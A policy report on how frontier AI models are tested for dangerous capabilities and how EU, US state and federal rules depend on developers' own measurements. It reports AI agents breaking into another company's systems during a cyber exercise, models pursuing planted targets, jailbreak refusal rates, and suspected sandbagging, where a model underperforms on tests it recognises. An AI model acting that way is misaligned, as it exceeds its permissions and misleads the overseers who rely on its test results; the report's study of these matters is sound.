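# Government standards and developers' own safety measurements of frontier AI models

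## What a model safety measurement is and what a standard is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, for example 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers test each new model before release, mostly for abilities that could help someone do grave harm, and use the results to decide whether the model is safe enough for use. They began doing this under their own policies. Governments are now writing standards that apply to every developer, which raises the question of whether these standards could replace developers' own measurements or whether each depends on the other.

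### How a developer measures a model

A model-level measurement is one or more tests of a particular model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its protections work. It starts with threat modelling, in which specialists in weapons or computer security set out the steps an attacker could take to cause severe harm and ask which ones a model might make easier.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes three common types of dangerous capability test in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In a relative assessment, the developer compares the new model's scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check the model for the particular ability that experts think amateurs now lack and would need to make a weapon, such as skill at the laboratory bench. In a threat simulation,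 some people attempt a long stretch of the attack with the model's help and others without it, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with automatic scoring) takes little time but often measures only part of what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, it estimated that its automated tests took a few days and its deepest expert testing took several weeks.

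These tests try to measure the most that a determined user could get out of the model, so testers reword their prompts, give the model software tools, and sometimes train it further on the task. The AI Security Institute thought it was still far from being able to claim that it had come near that maximum. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused the question or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

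Tests of behaviour measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, when they were supposed to be solving a cybersecurity exercise. OpenAI then built a test around the hardest tasks from that exercise and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

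A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, adding a classifier that blocks them, or restricting who gets access. Developers test safeguards by attacking them, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

To turn such results into a decision, a developer needs a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add protections or stop. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, where the thresholds lie and what it does when a model reaches one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025). Nine of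 them set capability thresholds, but on different scales. OpenAI grades cyber ability as High or Critical, while Anthropic has one level for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic credited the model with CB-1 but not CB-2.

Deciding that a model has reached a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI's Critical cyber level, for example, has no pass mark. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a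 public benchmark of exploit-writing, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI released the model two days later, even though it had crossed the threshold. The company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released the model with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of one model. The format varies, and Google splits the material between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Developers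 can also revise a card after the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a log of revisions, one of which corrects scores from a misconfigured health test.

### Efficacy and safety

A test can measure efficacy, meaning whether a model or a safeguard does what its developer claims. Judging safety also requires deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a test score is not enough to decide that. Astra's 91.5% is an efficacy figure, and a large improvement on 59%. Whether it is acceptable that 8.5% of hostile requests got through depends on how many people will try, what one success would give them, and what the other layers of protection catch. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers used in the public product, and noted in the card that the tests measure only one layer. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices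 for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises developers to test the whole system as well as the model alone.

The difference between a model's ability and its risk is clearest when one model is released in two configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a case. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so the two differ in risk even though their underlying ability is the same.

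Safety judgements also need a point of comparison. When a web search already turns up instructions for an explosive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring the marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to what the search would give. For other harms, it thinks the absolute level of risk matters more. Someone has to choose between these measures, because test results can't settle which one to use. The AI Security Institute considered the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe. A safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence to a conclusion about risk, would properly connect a measurement to a standard. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI treats them as something it is still working towards.

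### Three kinds of standard

In this report, a standard is a written rule or specification, binding or voluntary, for every developer. A safety framework is not a standard because it applies only to the company that wrote it. Standards for frontier models come in three kinds, and a single law can contain all three.

An outcome standard sets what result counts as safe enough. For example, a rule might ban the sale of any model that, with its safeguards on, can break into a well-defended network in more than one in ten attempts. OpenAI proposed something of this kind on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers showing adequate safeguards before they pass each limit.

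A process standard specifies what a developer must do, such as assess risks, keep records or report incidents. In the passage that METR quotes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds, but it lets them choose those thresholds.

A method standard fixes how a measurement must be made and reported. It might require every cyber test to give the model the same tools and time, and the developer to publish failed runs along with successful ones. An outcome standard is worth little without a method standard, because two companies could both report that they were under the limit and mean different things by it. OpenAI, for example, would base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI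 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check the company's figures because they come from its internal code.

Even for one model, results depend a good deal on the choice of test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a score substantially. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 model, for biological capability, it found slightly lower scores than before on one group of tests and small gains on another. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi guesses that the model recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. Nobody has shown this, and a difference in method could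 also explain the gap.

### An invented case

Suppose a company called Halden has finished a model, Halden 5, and wants to know whether it would help someone carry out cyberattacks. Suppose also that a standard in force requires every developer to test for this before release and report the results (process). The standard specifies a hardened practice network for the model to try to break into, the tools and hours it gets, and two series of runs, one with safeguards off and one with them on (method). It also requires the model's success rate with safeguards on to be below 10% (outcome).

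Halden could have written all of this itself, but under the standard it cannot skip the test, choose an easier network or change the limit after seeing the score. Its competitors also face the same terms.

If a standard limits a model's success rate but doesn't specify the number of runs, the company decides much of what the limit means. Suppose Halden does twelve runs with safeguards on and the model fails every time. A model that succeeds in 20% of runs would still fail twelve in a row about 7% of the time (0.8^12 ≈ 0.07), and one that succeeds in 10% would do so 28% of the time. To rule out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, Halden needs 29 failures in a row, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05.

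So Halden does 29 runs of each kind. The model breaks in during 18 of the runs with safeguards off and none of the runs with them on. Halden 5 passes, but it is a dangerous model whose safety depends on its safeguards. Neither number was in the standard, and nobody could have worked them out without running Halden 5.

Real tests have produced the same kind of surprise. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. However, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error had started both Astra models further inside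 the network than the researchers intended, and that the institute cautioned that real attackers would also have to get past safeguards and live defenders. In July OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below its own Critical threshold because the model could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish on hardened targets, but by September the company had a model above that threshold.

In an exercise separate from the standard and the 58 runs, Halden's testers send the model jailbreaks, and the safeguards stop 97 in 100. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with fifty tries would have about a 78% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97^50). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI includes a test that a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. Halden 5 has met the limit, but the limit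 doesn't account for repeated attempts. Either Halden or the people who wrote the standard will have to make the safety judgement about whether to release the model anyway.

### What "replace" can mean

When someone proposes that standards should replace developers' measurements, they may have any of three quite different changes in mind.

One change is to replace the developer's definition of "safe enough". A government or an industry body would set the 10% limit, and Halden would still run the tests. The shared capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November would be a change of this kind, though InfoCom notes that the company did not specify how anyone would enforce them.

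Another is to replace the developer as tester. Somebody else then runs Halden 5 on the practice network, perhaps against a limit that Halden chose. The tester could be UK AISI or its American counterpart CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026), a centre in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models and drafts guidance. It could also be an independent verification organisation, a private body that a government has approved or a law has named to check a developer's safety practices. So far, outside testing mostly adds to the developer's own tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems. OpenAI continues to run its own tests.

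The most radical change is to stop testing individual models. Release would then depend on something a regulator can check without running the model, such as its size or whether it has an approved set of safeguards. A law that applies only above 10^26 operations already does this to a limited extent for every model below that threshold. Developers themselves don't go this far, since even a relative assessment, the lightest capability test, involves running the new model on some benchmarks. In the invented case, Halden 5 would go on sale with its approved safeguards, and nobody would know about the 18 break-ins.

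These changes can be made separately, and evidence for one may not support another. If companies were found to grade their own models too leniently, that would be a reason to use a different tester, but not to eliminate the test.

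## What governments require of developers' tests in late 2026

By December 2026, seven laws, orders and agreements dealt with how developers test frontier models in the European Union and the United States. Four are laws: the EU's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. The other three are voluntary arrangements between the US federal government and the companies. None publishes a test score or level of risk that a model must stay under. They differ in who defines "safe enough", who runs the tests and who checks the results.

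### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU market as a whole. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the California and New York laws. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as having systemic risk, and a company can argue that its large model does not.

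Under Article 55, the company must evaluate such a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also attack the model to find weaknesses and document the attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't contain the protocols and relies instead on harmonised standards that the European standards bodies are supposed to write. Until those exist, a company can show that it complies by following a code of practice. A company that follows neither a code nor harmonised standards has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

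The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. That summer Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk the company defines its own tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company may release the model only if the company itself judges, with a margin for error, that the risk is acceptable.

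The Code is stricter about how companies test. A company must make its evaluations reproducible and try to draw as much capability out of the model as a likely attacker could. It must also use qualified outside evaluators alongside its own testers, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched for a suitable outside evaluator and found none. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and has to publish a summary at most.

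The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, although companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's programming interface or its source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

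The Commission may test a model itself only when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Ordinarily, the AI Office reads the company's account of its own tests. If the Commission did test a model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it could overrule the company's judgement that the model was safe enough. That decision would apply only to the model tested, and there is a good deal of room to argue about what counts as a "serious and substantiated concern".

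### California

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. The law, archived online in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the capability thresholds it sets for itself.

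The company must also describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". In a notice of the signing, the Governor of California (2025) described this requirement more strongly, as explaining how the company "has incorporated" such standards, but the statute itself seems to require less. A company that read an international standard, rejected it and explained why would apparently comply. If someone writes a good standard for measuring cyber capability, the clause will require every large developer to say publicly what it has done about the standard, but not to adopt it.

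SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition sets a minimum severity of harm, but not a probability of harm above which a company must hold a model back.

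The definition also settles part of the argument over marginal risk by excluding any risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, however severe the harm might be.

The company runs the tests. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The law appears to allow a company to use no outside evaluators, provided it says so. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the statute standardises only the topics to be reported and lets each company choose its tests.

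Nobody in the state government repeats the tests. Companies send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger to life, the company has to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $1 million according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2025).

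This makes a company's own framework legally binding, unlike the voluntary policies that came before, but the company can still rewrite it. Suppose Halden, the invented company from the previous section, had set the 10% limit in its own framework, and its new model then broke into the practice network in 15% of runs with safeguards on. Under the text of SB 53, Halden could raise the limit to 20%, provided it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

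The incident rules are also narrow. A critical safety incident requires a death, an injury, a catastrophe of the size just described, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so whether California would count the break-in as a reportable incident depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself and how strongly one takes the break-in as evidence of greater catastrophic risk.

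*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach this way: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The text of the statute develops the companies' role much more fully than the public bodies' role.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of SB 53 word for word, including the compute and revenue figures, the definition of catastrophic risk and the list of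 topics a developer's framework must cover. As under SB 53, developers choose their own thresholds and run their own tests.

New York's wording is slightly firmer in places. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, including standards, while a California framework describes how the company "approaches" it. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened.

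The larger differences are in oversight. New York is setting up an office for this law inside its Department of Financial Services, and the large developers will share its costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts and includes no test results. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

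Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in their law-firm note that the new office can also make rules. An office with technical staff might use this power to specify what a "detailed" account of a threshold must contain, and so move New York towards a method standard. The sections on frameworks and reports do not require it to do so.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adopts a framework similar to California's, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Its main addition is a requirement for audits, which begin in 2028. Because the law follows the California model, auditors would probably check each developer against its own framework. Such an audit could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but it would be less useful when the company had promised too little testing.

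### Federal testing before release

The federal government has no equivalent statute. Its main instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order's section on frontier models covers only cyber capabilities. It requires several agencies to build a classified benchmarking process within 60 days and to determine the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level.

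The order provides for a voluntary arrangement with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose those partners together. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order attaches no consequence to a bad result and states that nothing in its section on this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

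The NSA's threshold therefore determines which models get attention, like the 10^26 figure in the state laws, and is not a safety limit. It probably selects models better than that figure does because it measures ability directly. If Halden 5 reached the threshold and Halden took part, government testers would see the model early and could tell the company what they found, but Halden would still decide whether to release it.

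Outsiders know little about how this works in practice. In July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the standards under negotiation would set benchmarks and timelines for releases. It added that an earlier draft of the June order had provided for a much longer review. On 3 August the White House said that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start to use it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret, since a published test can end up in a model's training data and a detailed one might instruct attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is demanding.

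The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside party to catch errors. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways the arrangement could miss something: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, an intervention separate from the voluntary process.

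Federal testers also work under a second set of agreements, between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Shortly before the June order, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, these let the centre evaluate models before and after public release. This is the closest American policy comes to having government testers work alongside the developer's own.

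The agreements do not make a model's release depend on CAISI's findings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency about the tests. When a developer's results differ from CAISI's, the public may have only the developer's account.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Meta and Nvidia are not among the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft, which has such an agreement, did not sign the accord.

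The accord commits each company to four measures. The company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team is to check whether the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same thing. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

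The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. The accord also sets no technical standard for what the auditors must test.

That last gap limits what the audits can show. Auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If Halden meant its safeguards to stop 97 jailbreaks in 100 and they do, the auditor can report that they are operating as intended. This is useful, since management would otherwise be the only judge of whether its controls work, but the accord has no provision for anyone outside the company to judge whether 97 in 100 is safe enough.

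CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and each is to aim for a first meeting of its board committee on compliance. On this timetable the auditors could be in place a month before the standards, so the companies will choose them before anyone knows exactly what the job is. This may not matter much in practice, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company works.

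### The answers side by side

| Regime | Who defines "safe enough" | Who runs the tests | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer; the Commission can overrule it | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission in reserve | AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Developer | State receives reports; attorney general can sue | In force since January 2026 |
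| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | New state office; attorney general can sue | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Auditors | Audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Developer; the NSA decides only which models are covered | Federal agencies (cyber only), in addition to the developer | No outside check on the agencies | Voluntary; final since 3 August 2026 |
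| CAISI agreements | Developer | CAISI, in addition to the developer | No published check | Voluntary; five developers |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer; board committee | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

None of the seven arrangements sets a public numerical safety limit. The NSA's classified threshold may well be a number, but it is used to select models for early access, not to decide whether they are safe. The AI Act, the three state laws and the accord rely on the developer's own thresholds and tests, though under the AI Act the Commission can also test a model and overrule the company. The June order and the CAISI agreements add government testing but leave the release decision with the developer.

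The count depends on what one treats as a safety limit. These laws use many figures to set which models and companies they cover (such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue), which harms they address (such as 50 casualties) and how fast a company has to report (such as 72 hours). A developer could satisfy them all without learning whether its model was safe to release.

In late 2026, government standards are mostly process standards that depend on developers' own measurements. They have not taken over the definition of "safe enough" or the testing, the two main ways they could replace those measurements. If developers stopped testing, SB 53's transparency reports would have no results to summarise and the AI Office would have much less material to review.

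### Proposals that would change the answers

California may be the first to act. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened by executive order in September. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all developers. Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

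Adopting these proposals would change at least two of California's three entries in the table, since the state would define the baseline and someone other than the developer would test against it. California would also have a numerical limit if the baseline included an outcome standard and not only rules on process and method. The recommendations are not law, and the legislature would presumably have to act on most of them. Newsom's September order also told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws about independent verifiers and AI auditors.

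In early October, Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is to consult AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. By mid-October it had begun work and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The 120-day period ends in February 2027, and the force appears to have published no recommendations by early December.

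## The case for binding government standards

Under the three state laws and the September accord, each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in its plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that when companies define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards", and that the government must therefore set a minimum.

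On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", write binding safety rules. They also wanted mandatory independent audits of AI models. They called the companies' recent voluntary commitments a step forward, but said the commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

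"No standards" is a little too strong, since SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework and ARI calls the state laws necessary steps. But Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, could still loosen its limit, and ARI wants to prevent that.

### Wheeler and Khan on self-regulation

Tom Wheeler and Lina Khan have argued against leaving safety to the companies. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, and Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025.

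Wheeler (2026) argues in *Governing the AI Transition* that without rules, companies act "unilaterally in their own interest". *With AI we need both competition and safety*, an earlier Brookings essay that he co-wrote, predicts a race to the bottom in which some firms cut corners for profit and the rest of society suffers the consequences. A developer that spends two more months on testing loses customers to one that doesn't, even if both mean well. A rule that applies to everyone removes that competitive disadvantage.

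This argument depends more on the rule being uniform and enforceable than on a government drafting it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body led by the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls the offer "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it and giving the standards legal force.

Khan cites the precedent of Meta, which began to set up its own oversight around 2018, in her view mostly to hold off the government. Almost a decade later, jury trials revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Khan sees the same danger in AI companies' offers to police themselves. She also argues that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to these companies. She wants Congress to require testing of advanced AI systems, establish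 independent supervision, and possibly break up the largest AI companies.

The Meta case supports outside checking better than it supports government limits. Even under a government standard, a company can hide bad results if it runs the tests and nobody else sees them. Khan's point about existing law complicates ARI's slogan, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care applies a definition of "safe enough" that the company didn't write. But the court applies it only after the harm, which is too late for the catastrophes that the state laws address.

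House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the models. Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never legislate on medicine, energy or aeroplanes, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Lieu is right that legislators needn't be experts themselves, but they do need an agency that has experts. Whether the government can build one for AI is a separate question.

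### How the ARI blueprint would work

ARI's plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would also apply to models they use only internally, since a model can become dangerously capable before the public sees it.

Each developer would publish a safety framework that addresses five risk domains:

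- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, including influence operations by foreign states
- autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control

For each domain, the framework would have to explain how the developer tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also give the thresholds, "expressed in terms of model behavior or evaluation results", at which the developer must act, and specify when the developer notifies the federal authorities.

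Up to this point the plan resembles SB 53, but it adds a federal regulator that would set minimum standards for every framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. The regulator would draw on developers' published commitments, analysis by CAISI, independent research and its own examiners' findings. It would make the final decision, though developers could advise it. If one company showed that a stronger protection worked, the regulator could require it of every company in the next cycle. No revision could reduce the public's margin of safety.

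ARI then distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether that framework meets the federal minimum. If Halden promises to stop 97 of every 100 jailbreaks and does so, but the federal minimum is 99, it passes on compliance and fails on adequacy. The auditors under the September accord, and probably those in Illinois, would catch only a failure of compliance.

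The two checks can also conflict. If Halden promised to stop 995 jailbreaks in 1,000 and stopped 992, it would break its own framework while doing better than the law required. A cautious lawyer would tell Halden to promise only the legal minimum of 99 in 100. A binding minimum could therefore make the most ambitious frameworks less ambitious, even as it improves the worst ones.

At first, government examiners would do all the checking. One team would test the models, and another would inspect the company's practices, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks. ARI wants both because a test can reveal that a company did nothing after its model crossed a threshold, but it may take an inspection to reveal that the company never ran the test.

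Private verifiers could take on part of the work later, in three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. The government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine the developer in each risk domain.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine each domain. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

A domain would move to the next phase only when a designated official certified that enough accredited verifiers existed. The government would keep doing a share of the examinations in every phase, so it could still repeat a verifier's work. Only compliance checks could move to private firms. ARI would never delegate judgements of adequacy, because it regards them as matters of public policy.

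Developers would also report how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change. ARI argues that these reports are needed because automated research could speed up progress in every other domain until the review cycle fell behind.

If a danger arose that the standards didn't foresee, named senior officials could order a company to halt a model's development, internal use or release, or to recall it. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of severe harm, either present or imminent.

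### Whether government tests would take the developer's place

ARI would replace the developer's definition of "safe enough" but would still require developers to test their models, explain their methods and publish the results at release. Government examiners would also test the models.

Several bills put more weight on government testing. The earliest is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It also seems to come closest to replacing the developer as tester. It would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that deployed a model without taking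 part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The programme would run classified tests, including attacks by specialists as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and give the developer a formal report. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could release its model even if it did badly. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that drew on the results and could recommend licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

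The bill would add a second tester and leave the developer's definition of "safe enough" untouched. It neither forbids nor requires the developer's own tests, so if it were the only law in force, a company could stop testing and rely on the Energy Department. That outcome doesn't seem to be intended, and the state laws would still require each company to assess its own models.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require companies to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release and would fine those that fail to comply at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, without a compute threshold. Someone therefore has to test a model to determine whether the law would cover it, and the developer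 is best placed to do that before release.

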